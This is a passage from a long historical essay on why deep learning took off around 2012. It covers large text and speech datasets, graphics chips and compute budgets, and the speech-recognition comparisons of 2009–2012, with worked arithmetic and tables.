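Suppose "sat on the" occurs 1,000 times and "mat" follows it 20 times. "Mat" scores 0.02. "Rug" never follows "sat on the", but it follows "on the" 100 times out of 50,000, which is 0.002, so its score is 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.0008. The scores of all possible next words don't add up to 1, so they aren't true probabilities. Kneser-Ney smoothing gives true probabilities but takes much more computation. Brants and colleagues found that Stupid Backoff came close to its quality as the amount of text grew. This makes sense, because with more text, the program has to fall back on counts for shorter phrases less often.

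In 2009, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira used such results to argue, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" built on less data. One of their examples was a program that fills the hole left when someone cuts an unwanted car or person out of a photograph, using pieces of other photographs. The program did poorly when it had thousands of photographs to draw on, but quite well when it had millions.

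"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009) gives a still useful explanation of why speech recognition and translation had advanced fastest. People transcribe and translate every day because someone needs the result, so large collections of inputs with the right outputs already exist. But nobody marks the grammatical structure of sentences as part of an ordinary job, so a program that learns to do it needs examples from paid experts, who are slow and often disagree.

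Only some of the manifesto's technical advice matches later practice. Halevy and colleagues recommended learning from unlabelled text, which is how language models now begin their training. But they also recommended memorising the data instead of summarising it in a fixed set of parameters, and they distrusted abstract representations that do not correspond to words. Deep networks have a fixed set of parameters and hidden layers full of such representations. So three years before AlexNet, three of the best-known advocates of data, at a company that had more of it than almost anyone, were recommending something close to the opposite of deep learning. Large datasets alone were evidently not enough to persuade researchers to use neural networks.

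### What mobile phones supplied

People often mention smartphones in the history of deep learning, but not always as a source of data. Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded*, for instance, presents the phone as the place where neural networks reached the public. Phones also supplied speech, photographs and, indirectly, text. The evidence for their importance is quite different for each.

The collection of speech data is the best documented, and it began with ordinary telephones. In 2007 Google launched GOOG-411, a free American phone number. Callers named a city and a business, and the program looked up the business and connected the call. Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice-president, said she was somewhat sceptical that the service would ever pay for itself, but Google wanted the recordings. "So we need a lot of people talking," she said in an interview quoted by Garg (2009) in *A question about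 Google and Google voice*.

*Deploying GOOG-411*, by Bacchiani, Beaufays and colleagues, reports that Google saved the calls, had them transcribed and used them to retrain the system. Google tested the system on the newest recordings and added older ones to the training set, which soon held thousands of hours of speech.

A speech recogniser of this type has two main parts. The acoustic model matches sounds to words, and the language model estimates which words are likely to occur together. Bacchiani and colleagues tested each with different amounts of data. They measured the share of requests that the system correctly accepted, with the rate of false acceptances held at 10%. Training the acoustic model, which was not a neural network, on 64 times as much speech raised this share by only 8 percentage points. They suggested that the gain was small because the training calls already closely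 matched the test calls, some of which came from the same people asking for the same things.

The language model gained much more from extra data. When it was trained only on transcribed calls, 64 times as many transcripts raised correct acceptances by 18 points, or about 3 points for each doubling. But a model trained on typed Google Maps searches was still 6 points better, so even in a telephone service, typed web searches were the most useful guide to what callers would say. At 3 points per doubling, two more doublings of the transcripts would close the gap, which fits the researchers' own estimate that they needed four times as much speech data.

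The pattern continued when voice search moved to smartphones. Google launched Search by Voice in November 2008, after GOOG-411 (Schalkwyk, 2010, *Google Search by Voice*). One early user reported in a blog post, *Google Voice Search*, that it got 95% of his searches right when he spoke in a cadence he had perfected on GOOG-411, compared with 60–70% for his friends and family.

By 2011 the number of spoken searches had more than doubled in a year. Schalkwyk (2011) explains in *Google Americas Faculty Summit Day 1* that the team could transcribe a hundred hours or more of searches and train on them, but the model then stopped improving as more recordings came in. The team therefore kept adding new searches that nobody had transcribed, presumably using the program's own guesses as labels. Banko and Brill's experiment suggests that this can help for a while and then make the results worse. The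 language model learned from 230 billion words, again from typed searches.

Google and Microsoft both trained neural networks on these recordings. Google's researchers used 5,870 hours of Voice Search for the network in *Application Of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks To Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*. At Microsoft, Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2012) used recordings from Bing's mobile voice search in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition*. Google's network had a word error rate 3.7 percentage points lower than the company's older system, even though the older system had learned from a much larger dataset. The phone logs were useful to both systems, so they cannot explain why the network did better.

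Phone cameras probably contributed little to the breakthrough of 2012. ImageNet's makers gathered their pictures between 2007 and 2010, when the iPhone was new and most people still took photographs with ordinary cameras. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the pictures came from phones.

The clearest example of a network trained on phone photographs came in 2018, when Dhruv Mahajan and others at Facebook used 3.5 billion public pictures from Instagram, a service that began as a phone app. They used people's hashtags as labels, so they didn't have to pay anyone to check them. Hashtags are unreliable, since people may tag a picture with something that isn't in it. Mahajan and colleagues then trained the network further on ImageNet, and its first guess was right for 85.4% of pictures, a record at the time. This is good evidence that having a huge number of cheap labels can make up for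 their errors. But it came six years after AlexNet, so it shows how phone photographs helped deep learning after it had already succeeded.

Text typed on phones is the hardest to trace, because some of the methods for learning from it deliberately avoid collecting it. The best known is federated learning, which Google developed for its keyboard app, among other uses. A phone downloads the current network, trains it for a while on what its owner has typed, and sends back only the changed weights. The server averages the results from many phones, giving more influence to phones with more examples:

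new weight = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … )

Here n₁ is the number of examples on the first phone, w₁ is the weight that phone sends back, and so on. If a phone with 100 sentences returns a weight of 0.52 and one with 300 sentences returns 0.48, the new weight is (52 + 144) / 400 = 0.49. The server then sends the updated network out again, and the process repeats.

In 2018 Andrew Hard and others at Google reported that a next-word predictor trained by federated learning did slightly better than one trained on the company's servers. They attributed this to the typing on phones being better suited to the task. Federated learning works on real phones, but it came well after the revival, and the keyboard networks were tiny by the standards of large language models. There is little public evidence that people's private typing trained those larger models. However, Meta says the training data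 for Llama 4, a language model it released in 2025, includes public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and people must have written many of those on phones.

### Text that supplies its own labels

Banko and Brill did not expect anyone to mark the grammar of a billion words by hand soon. Their method of hiding a word and having a program predict it needs no hand labelling, and it works for any word, not just those that people confuse. This is the idea behind self-supervised learning, in which a program trains on raw data by predicting parts of it from other parts. Most language models predict the next token from the ones before it, so a text of 1,000 tokens provides about 1,000 training examples, each with the right answer already in the text.

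The usual measure of error is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token:

L = −(1/T) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

T is the number of tokens, and x₁ is the first. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to the sum. At a probability of 0.5, it adds 0.69. Backpropagation can use this error just as it uses the error on a labelled photograph.

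The web provides text, and its users sometimes filter it for quality. To train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, OpenAI collected pages linked in Reddit posts with enough upvotes. The voters played roughly the same role as the Mechanical Turk workers had for ImageNet, but unpaid and without knowing it. Outsiders rebuilt OpenAI's collection as OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens.

GPT-3, in 2020, relied mostly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. After filtering, OpenAI had 410 billion tokens from this archive, along with books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit. It trained the model on 300 billion tokens, about 60% of them (180 billion) from Common Crawl. This left more than half of the filtered archive unused, while the model was trained on Wikipedia more than three times over. OpenAI had more web text than it could use and preferred to repeat the sources it considered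 better. Some researchers now worry that the supply of text will run out.

The sizes of these collections do not rise steadily:

| Year | Text | Size | What learned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Banko and Brill | 1 billion words | Perceptron, naive Bayes and two others |
| 2007 | Brants and colleagues | 2 trillion tokens | Counts of n-grams |
| 2011 | Google voice search, from Schalkwyk | 230 billion words | Counts of n-grams |
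| 2019 | OpenWebText | 9 billion tokens | Neural networks |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 300 billion tokens | Neural network |
| 2025 | Qwen3, from Alibaba | 36 trillion tokens | Neural network |
| 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, from Meta | About 40 trillion tokens, including images | Neural network |

The figures for 2025 are among the largest that any developer has disclosed, but the makers of the strongest models rarely publish theirs. The oddest feature of the table is that GPT-3 was trained on about a seventh as much text as Google's n-gram counter had used thirteen years earlier. Words and tokens are slightly different units, but not different enough to explain this. The *1 Billion Word Language Model Benchmark*, a standard test for language models, built from 2011 news text, came between the two and was smaller still, at about one two-thousandth the size of the 2007 collection.

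A lack of data alone does not easily explain why neural networks took so long to succeed. It fits the case of images, since ImageNet appeared in 2009 and a neural network won its contest three years later. But large collections of text were available more than a decade before GPT-3. Google's n-gram models learned from the same kind of example as GPT-3, because counting which words follow which also requires no labels.

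Most neural-network researchers did not have the text that Google had, which may explain why those at universities were slow to train on so much of it, but doesn't explain why Google was slow too. In 2006 Google released counts from a trillion words of web text, but not the text itself, and it left out any n-gram that occurred fewer than 40 times. A network that learns from whole pages can't do much with a table of common phrases. Large public crawls came later.

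Cardon and colleagues credit the revival to both massive data and growing computing power. The history of datasets alone can't show how much each contributed, because graphics chips arrived in the same years as ImageNet. For text, though, the arithmetic suggests that computing power mattered more. A program that counts n-grams needs only a handful of operations per token. Training a neural network takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needed about a trillion operations per token. Training it on the 2 trillion tokens that Google had in 2007 would have taken about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

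## Where the computing power came from: graphics chips and growing budgets

A good desktop processor in 2007 could do perhaps 10 billion operations a second. Training a network like GPT-3 on Google's 2 trillion tokens requires 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would have taken that processor about six million years. Training at this scale became possible because arithmetic got much cheaper, above all on chips designed for video games, and because companies became willing to buy huge amounts of it.

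### Why a games chip suits a neural network

One matrix multiplication computes all the weighted sums for a layer. Suppose a layer has two units, one with weights 1 and 2 and the other with weights 3 and −1, and processes two examples, (2, 1) and (0, 5). The first unit's sums are 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and 1 × 0 + 2 × 5 = 10. The second unit's are 5 and −5. Multiplying the matrix of weights by the matrix of examples gives these four numbers. None of the sums depends on another, so four processors could compute them at the same time.

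The backward pass has the same form. If W holds the weights, X the inputs and D the error signals that reach the layer, training takes three matrix multiplications:

sums for the units = W × X

slopes for the weights = D × Xᵀ

error signals for the layer below = Wᵀ × D

The raised T means rows and columns swap places. Everything else, such as applying the ReLU, takes only a few operations per number, so these products account for nearly all the computation.

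An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a few powerful cores that can carry out almost any list of instructions. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, attributes its weakness at neural network calculations to the single channel that carries data between processor and memory. Processing examples in batches eases the problem. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, and a chip that processes one example at a time must fetch every weight for each example. With a batch of 100 examples, it can use each weight 100 times per fetch.

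A graphics chip, or GPU, has many weak cores. In a game, a small program called a pixel shader calculates the colour of each pixel many times a second. A shader can set only its own pixel, so the chip can process pixels in any order and as many at once as its cores allow, as Steinkraus, Buck and Simard explain in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*. The Nvidia card that Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* had 240 cores. Its designers made room for them by leaving out much of the circuitry that a CPU uses to store recent data and decide what to do next.

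A graphics card is fast only once the data is in its memory. Raina and colleagues found that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, most of it spent moving data on and off the card. They estimated that arithmetic took only 0.5% of the time. That figure is probably too low, because it implies 20 trillion operations a second, about twenty times what good programmers got from newer cards in 2013. But they were right to keep the weights on the card throughout training and send the examples over in large chunks.

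### From disguised pictures to CUDA

The first people to run neural networks on graphics cards had to express their calculations as graphics operations. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, stored the weights and inputs as textures, the patterns that games apply to surfaces, and read the results as pixel colours. Their network, which finds text in images, ran about twenty times faster on the card than on a CPU. Creating the textures took nearly nine-tenths of the remaining time. They had already trained the network and used the card only to run it.

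In 2005 Steinkraus and colleagues trained a neural network on graphics cards, using MNIST digits. With 1,000 hidden units, an Nvidia card was 3.3 times as fast as their own basic program on a CPU. Intel's library of tuned routines made the same CPU 2.2 times faster, which reduced the card's advantage to about 1.5 times. With 200 hidden units, the CPU was faster. A card from ATI, Nvidia's rival, was seven times as fast as the basic program, but it calculated with only 24-bit numbers. Training adds many tiny changes to the weights, and the card lost so much to rounding that the error rate doubled.

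Convolutional networks needed another trick, because sliding a detector across an image isn't obviously a matrix multiplication. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard described one in 2006 in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*. Their program copies the patch of pixels at each position into its own column, then multiplies all the columns by the detectors' weights. A detector with 25 weights and 576 positions needs a table of 14,400 numbers, many of them repeats. Despite the extra copying, training and running became 2.4 to 3.0 times faster on a CPU and 3.1 to 4.1 times faster on a GPU, so most of the gain came from rearranging the sums rather than from the graphics chip.

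In late 2006, Nvidia announced CUDA, software that let people write ordinary programs for its cards without disguising their calculations as graphics. According to Understanding AI, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped that scientists would use it for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Few did at first, and downloads fell for three years after peaking in 2009. Hinton's group used CUDA for speech recognition in 2009, and Hinton told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards. He then asked Nvidia for a free card, but the company refused.

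Raina and colleagues at Stanford published the most careful early measurements. They knew the results of Banko and Brill and of Brants and colleagues, and wanted complex networks to learn from as much data as simple programs could. They wanted to train deep belief networks, the kind that Hinton had trained by layer-wise pretraining in 2006. Published examples had 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters, and Raina and colleagues wanted 100 million.

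Their comparison used a dual-core CPU with well-tuned software. The times are for one layer to process a million examples:

| Parameters in the layer | CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 4 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

The jump to a 68-fold speedup was partly due to the CPU's poor performance. From the second row to the third, the layer became nine times larger but the CPU took 31 times as long, so a better CPU program might have narrowed the gap. For work on many small matrices, the graphics card was only about ten times faster. Even so, training a four-layer network with 100 million parameters now took about a day instead of several weeks, so researchers could test an idea and, if it failed, try another in the same week. Scherer,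 Schulz and Behnke reported a hundredfold gain for convolutional networks in *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors*.

### Sixteen thousand cores or twelve cards

Google got computing power another way, by using many ordinary machines. In 2012 Quoc Le and others there trained a network with over a billion parameters on frames from YouTube videos. Training took a few days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. Although the frames were unlabelled, some of the network's units came to respond to faces or cats.

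Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated the experiment with three machines, each holding four gaming cards, in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013). Their network had 1.8 billion parameters and learned from 10 million YouTube thumbnails. Its best face unit distinguished faces from other pictures with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for guessing. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) presented the work as good news for "cash-strapped companies and institutions".

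Coates and colleagues also had to change the connections between machines and the design of the neural network to suit graphics chips. A card could compute a gradient for 250 million parameters in milliseconds per image, but copying the numbers to another machine over an ordinary office network would have taken at least 8 seconds. They bought much faster connections and gave each card its own part of the neural network. Their first program ran at 300 billion operations a second on chips capable of more than a trillion. They then grouped the units into blocks, with every unit in a block taking input from the same patch of the image. This turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplication and raised the speed to between 700 and 900 billion operations a second.

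Coates and colleagues then used 16 machines to train a network of 11 billion parameters in about three days. Its best units scored lower than those of the smaller network, with 86.5% on faces, compared with 88.2%, and 69.4% on cats, compared with 73.0%. Adding non-linearities and tuning the larger network at length improved its scores only slightly, and the researchers thought that networks of this size might need new methods. The result suggests that computing power was not enough by itself. They had more of it than almost anyone outside Google, but without labels or a better design they could not use it to improve recognition.

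### Software that let others join in

In the 1990s, anyone who wanted to train a neural network usually had to write the software first. LeCun (2019) recalls in *Deep Learning Hardware* that he and Léon Bottou began writing their own simulator in 1987, but it did not become open source until 2002, when few people wanted it. Steinkraus and colleagues similarly complained that researchers who used special chips could not share results with people who lacked the hardware or the patience.

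Theano, Torch and Caffe, free libraries that spread with the third wave, removed most of this labour. The user describes a network as a series of standard parts, and the library works out the gradients and runs the arithmetic on a graphics card. Alex Krizhevsky, who built AlexNet, also released his fast GPU code, cuda-convnet. Google's *TensorFlow* (2016) could spread the same network over CPUs, GPUs and Google's own AI chips (TPUs).

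LeCun argues that better methods, larger datasets and cheap GPUs made the record results possible, and that software libraries let other people repeat them because all the small tricks were built in. He says that within two years of AlexNet, almost everyone in computer vision was using convolutional networks. Malik similarly remembers that the field's doubts faded only when other groups had repeated the success. The libraries explain why the field converted so quickly, but not the first victories, because Ciresan and Krizhevsky wrote their own GPU code.

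### Cheaper arithmetic and larger budgets

The zip-code network of 1989 is small enough to count its training compute by hand. It does about 64,000 multiply-adds to classify one digit. The usual convention, which Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* follows, counts each multiply-add as two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on one digit costs 64,000 × 2 × 3 = 384,000 operations. Twenty-three passes through 7,291 digits make 167,693 presentations:

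384,000 × 167,693 ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

Spread over three days, this is only about 250,000 operations a second.

Training AlexNet took about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, based on about 0.7 billion multiply-adds per photograph and roughly 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs. That figure is plausible for its date. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fits a trend line to milestone systems, and the line stands at about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2012. For recent models, the best figures are estimates by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, which puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Our World in Data, GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate of any model.

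| Year | Network | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Zip-code network | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 7 million times |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 700,000 times |
| 2025 | Grok 4, from xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 times |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 times |

Bigger budgets contributed almost nothing to the first increase. AlexNet trained for about six days on a computer with two gaming cards, which probably cost no more than a Sun workstation had in 1989. After adjusting for the longer training run, its computer did arithmetic about 3.5 million times faster than the workstation. By Schmidhuber's rule of thumb, computing should have become 40,000 times cheaper over those 23 years. That leaves a further speedup of about 90 times, close to the gains that Raina and colleagues and Scherer and colleagues measured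 when they moved from CPUs to GPUs. The match is partly luck, because Schmidhuber's rule is rough and may already include some of the benefit of graphics chips. But it suggests that GPUs brought AlexNet forward by about ten years.

Sevilla and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger sample. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This suggests that most of the growth came from cheaper chips and that budgets rose little, although the estimate is based on only 19 systems over almost sixty years. From 2010 to 2022, training compute doubled about every six months, or quadrupled every year. Moore's law accounts for a factor of about 1.4 a year. The remaining factor of about 2.8 must have come from buying more chips, running them for longer and choosing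 chips better suited to the work. Over twelve years, that remaining factor compounds to about 260,000.

Much of this money arrived after deep learning had been shown to work. Sevilla and colleagues identify a separate group of very large systems from late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which companies trained with 10 to 100 times the usual amount of computing, though they are not confident that the group is distinct. Large budgets therefore help explain the progress from AlexNet to GPT-3, but they came too late to explain AlexNet. The exact start of the deep learning era is harder to date, because there is no visible jump in the data and the trends look much the same whether it begins in 2010 or 2012.

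Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of leading language models is growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. If chips also improve by a factor of 1.4 a year, about the pace of Moore's law, the number of chips per run has to grow about 2.5-fold a year to reach fivefold growth. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper arithmetic then accounts for only about a fifth of the growth and spending for the rest. AI chips have probably improved faster than Moore's law, so the true share of cheaper arithmetic is likely to be higher, but spending would still account for much more of the growth.

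Such growth is hard to sustain. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The largest training runs have therefore been taking up a growing share of that capacity or running for longer. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. The small increase in training compute from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra might be an early sign of a slowdown, but about half of notable models, including many of the newest, have no compute estimate. Companies also differ in how much computing power they use. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement from Anthropic that its leading models have mostly needed no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

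### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Deep learning is her main example. Backpropagation and convolutional networks both existed by 1989, but CPUs were bad at matrix multiplication, and progress had to wait until researchers repurposed graphics chips (GPUs) made for video games. She illustrates the change by comparing Google's system of 16,000 CPU cores with the GPU system that Coates and colleagues built. She says the second system used two CPU cores and four GPUs, but the published experiment used 24 cores and 12 GPUs.

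There is good evidence that graphics chips favoured some methods over others. In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues considered support vector machines, decision trees and several other popular techniques for their graphics card, but rejected them all because they needed to fetch too much from memory, which left neural networks. This partly answers the objection that cheaper computing should have helped every method equally. However, Raina and colleagues mention that another group had support vector machines running on GPUs by 2008. That was four years before AlexNet, and neural networks still overtook them.

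The neural chips of the 1990s look like a counterexample to Hooker's argument. Bell Labs spent a decade designing them. One, ANNA, ran convolutional networks about 500 times faster than the best workstations and read zip codes about as accurately. A 500-fold speed-up would have cut the zip-code network's three days of training to about nine minutes. If neural networks had lacked only suitable hardware, ANNA should have started a revival. Instead, Bell Labs dropped it in favour of software on ordinary signal-processing chips, and most machine-learning researchers lost interest in neural networks soon afterwards.

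ANNA was no substitute for a GPU, however, because it was built to run networks, not to train them. It stored each weight with 6 bits, which allows only 64 values, and each unit's output with 3. Rounding would have erased most of the small weight changes that gradient descent makes, since even 24 bits were too few for Steinkraus and colleagues. ANNA's failure is therefore weak evidence about what cheap, fast training would have done in 1992. Researchers would also have needed large datasets, which LeCun recalls existed for only a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech.

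Hooker attributes the failure of such chips to three problems: each new version needed expensive custom silicon, the projects shared no software, and no consumer market paid for improvements. GPUs had none of these problems. Gamers paid for their development, a good card cost a few hundred dollars in 2005, and a program written for one generation ran faster on the next. This explanation is convincing, but it adds conditions to the lottery theory, and a theory that can add a condition after each failure is hard to refute. Hooker concedes that it is hard to test whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

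Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, call the lottery "obviously an incomplete explanation", since the breakthrough in computer vision also involved many new techniques. They add that deep learning is one of the few methods that can use warehouse-scale data and computing. That is a merit of the method, even if nobody could see it before computing on that scale existed. Luck therefore explains the timing better than the outcome. Gamers happened to pay for the right chip in the 2000s, but a method that keeps improving with more arithmetic would probably have succeeded eventually on any hardware that made arithmetic cheap.

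Luck has played a smaller part since 2012, because companies now design chips around neural networks. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges researchers to influence hardware in this way, while *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for the transformer, the design behind most language models, could shut out better ideas. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image recogniser meant to handle rotated objects better. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, so few people can afford to test whether a large one would work.

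## The contests of 2009 to 2012 in speech and image recognition

Between 2009 and 2012, researchers tested neural networks against the methods that had displaced them, first in speech recognition and then in image recognition. The networks won nearly every comparison, sometimes by a wide margin. Their rivals usually had the same training data, so the results are a good test of whether large datasets alone made the difference. Teams could use as much computing power as they liked, which makes its role hard to judge from these results.

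### Training one layer at a time

The speech networks that started the revival used layer-wise pretraining, which Hinton, Osindero and Teh had tested on handwritten digits in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006). This method trains each layer separately, so no error signal has to pass intact through the whole network.

The building block is a restricted Boltzmann machine. It has a layer of visible units, which hold the pixels, and a layer of hidden units. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and each connection has a single weight that works in both directions. Hidden unit j turns on at random, with probability

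p(h_j = 1) = σ(b_j + v₁w₁_j + v₂w₂_j + …)

Here v₁ is the first pixel, w₁_j is its weight to hidden unit j, σ is the sigmoid curve, and b_j is an adjustable number that makes the unit more or less likely to turn on. Training needs no labels:

1. Feed in a digit, and turn each hidden unit on or off with the probability above.
2. Run the same weights in reverse to reconstruct the pixels from the hidden units.
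3. Work out the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
4. Change each weight by ε × (v_i h_j for the real digit − v_i h_j for the reconstruction), where ε is a small step size.
5. After many digits, freeze the weights and use the hidden units' values as the data for a second machine, then stack a third on top.
6. Adjust all the layers together.

Suppose a pixel and a hidden unit are both on for the real digit, so their product is 1. In the reconstruction, the pixel is off, so the product is 0. With a step size of 0.1, the weight between them rises by 0.1, which makes the hidden unit more likely to turn that pixel on next time. If the reconstruction matches the digit, the weight does not change.

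The 2006 network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and about 1.7 million weights. It received labels only at the top layer. Training the layers separately took a few hours per layer on an ordinary processor and gave a test error of 2.49% on MNIST. Adjusting all the layers together was much slower, but it reduced the error to 1.25% and brought the total training time to about a week. Speech researchers later added an output layer and used plain backpropagation for this joint adjustment.

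Hinton and colleagues argued that a label carries very little information. Picking one digit out of ten takes 3.3 bits, so all 60,000 MNIST labels hold about 200,000 bits, far fewer than the number of weights in the network. A 784-pixel image holds much more information than a label, so a network that has to reconstruct the image can use more weights without overfitting.

The 1.25% error rate, though, was only slightly better than the 1.4% a support vector machine had scored, a difference of 15 digits in 10,000. Ordinary backpropagation had scored about 1.5%. When Hinton and colleagues left their network running for another six weeks, its error varied between 1.12% and 1.31%, a wider range than its lead over the support vector machine. The comparison also covered only programs with no built-in knowledge of images. A convolutional network trained with backpropagation on artificially distorted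 digits had already reached 0.4%. The result mattered mostly because it gave a few researchers a reason to try deep networks on other problems.

### Speech: one part swapped, the rest left alone

A speech recogniser of the time cut sound into short slices, usually a hundredth of a second apart. It then searched for the words that best fit the slices, using a hidden Markov model, which represents each speech sound as a short chain of states. It scored the fit with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the typical sound of each state as a blend of bell curves. The new systems replaced only the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network, so comparing them with the older systems isolates the network's effect better than most comparisons do.

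The old systems also supplied the training labels. People had transcribed the words, but nobody had marked which state each slice of sound belonged to. An existing recogniser with Gaussian mixtures assigned the states by matching the transcript to the sound, and the network learned to predict them. Networks performed better when the recogniser that produced their labels was better.

In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton began with TIMIT, a small collection of sentences read aloud on which researchers had tested many methods of identifying speech sounds. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a later joint paper by groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, collects the scores. A pretrained network with six hidden layers got 22.4% of the sounds wrong, compared with 23.4% for the same kind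 of network started from random weights. Most earlier methods had error rates between 24% and 27%.

But at about the same time, an IBM group used techniques from large commercial systems to reduce the error rate of Gaussian mixtures on TIMIT to 21.7%. Networks then did better again, at 20.7%, with eight layers and a less processed form of the sound. Engineers had designed the usual processing to suit Gaussian mixtures, and it removed information that a network could use. TIMIT results alone were limited evidence, because the test had only 192 sentences and gains on it often failed to carry over to harder tasks.

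The harder tasks came next. In the table, the error is the percentage of words wrong, except for Bing, where it is the percentage of sentences with any mistake.

| Test | Hours of training speech | Neural network | Gaussian mixtures, same speech | Gaussian mixtures, more speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing mobile voice search | 24 | 30.4% | 36.2% | |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 17.5% | 18.8% | |
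| Switchboard telephone conversations | 309 | 18.5% | 27.4% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 47.6% | 52.3% | |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 12.3% | | 16.0% (far more than 5,870 hours) |

The table gives no sign that the networks' lead grew with the amount of training data, as it should have if large datasets were the reason they won. From top to bottom, the networks cut the error by 16%, 7%, 32%, 9% and 23%. The tests and the quality of the rival systems varied, so these figures do not rule out a trend. IBM's broadcast news system allows a comparison within a single task. IBM's researchers used a deep network to supply inputs to the Gaussian mixtures rather than to replace them, which lowered the error by 1.3 percentage points with 50 hours of speech but by only 0.5 points with 430 hours.

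The Bing result, by George Dahl and others at Microsoft, is the hardest to explain by the amount of data. Their network learned from 24 hours of transcribed speech, while the Berkeley group's largest network had learned from 142 hours in 1998. When the Microsoft researchers doubled the transcribed speech to 48 hours, the share of sentences the network got right rose from 69.6% to 71.7%. The switch from Gaussian mixtures to a network had raised it by 5.8 points, nearly three times as much. Extra speech without transcripts, used only for pretraining, added 0.2 points.

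Every slice of speech is a training example, so "only 24 hours" is a little misleading. At a hundred slices a second, 24 hours gives 8.6 million examples, about seven times the number of pictures in the ImageNet contest, although neighbouring slices are nearly identical. The network was still big for that amount of speech. It had five hidden layers of 2,048 units, and the connections among those layers and to its 761 outputs had about 18 million weights, which left about half an example per weight. Ellis and Morgan had recommended 25 examples per weight in 1999, when training time was their tightest limit.

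A single pass through the data took only about four times as much arithmetic for Microsoft's network as for the Berkeley run of 1998, since Berkeley's network was far smaller but was trained on more speech. By Schmidhuber's rule of thumb, computing becomes four times cheaper in about three years. The difference in total arithmetic was larger, because pretraining needs extra passes and the Microsoft team had to try many designs. Even so, a lack of computing power probably explains only part of the delay in speech recognition. A well-equipped group could have trained one such network years earlier if it had known which one to train.

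### Which change helped

In 2011, Frank Seide and others at Microsoft changed a speech recognition system for Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations, one step at a time. Every row except the last uses the same 309 hours of speech.

| System | Parameters | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 29.4 million | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one slice at a time | 43.6 million | 29.4% |
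| The same, plus five slices on either side | 45.1 million | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers | 45.1 million | 19.6% |
| New labels from a better recogniser | 45.1 million | 18.6% |
| Two-thirds of the weights removed | 15.2 million | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours, adapted to each speaker | 102.4 million | 18.6% |

Given a single slice of audio, the network with one hidden layer did worse than the Gaussian mixtures, despite having more parameters. Adding neighbouring slices improved it by 3.7 points. Going from one hidden layer to seven, with the same data and number of parameters, improved it by another 6.1 points. This is some of the best evidence from the period that depth itself helped.

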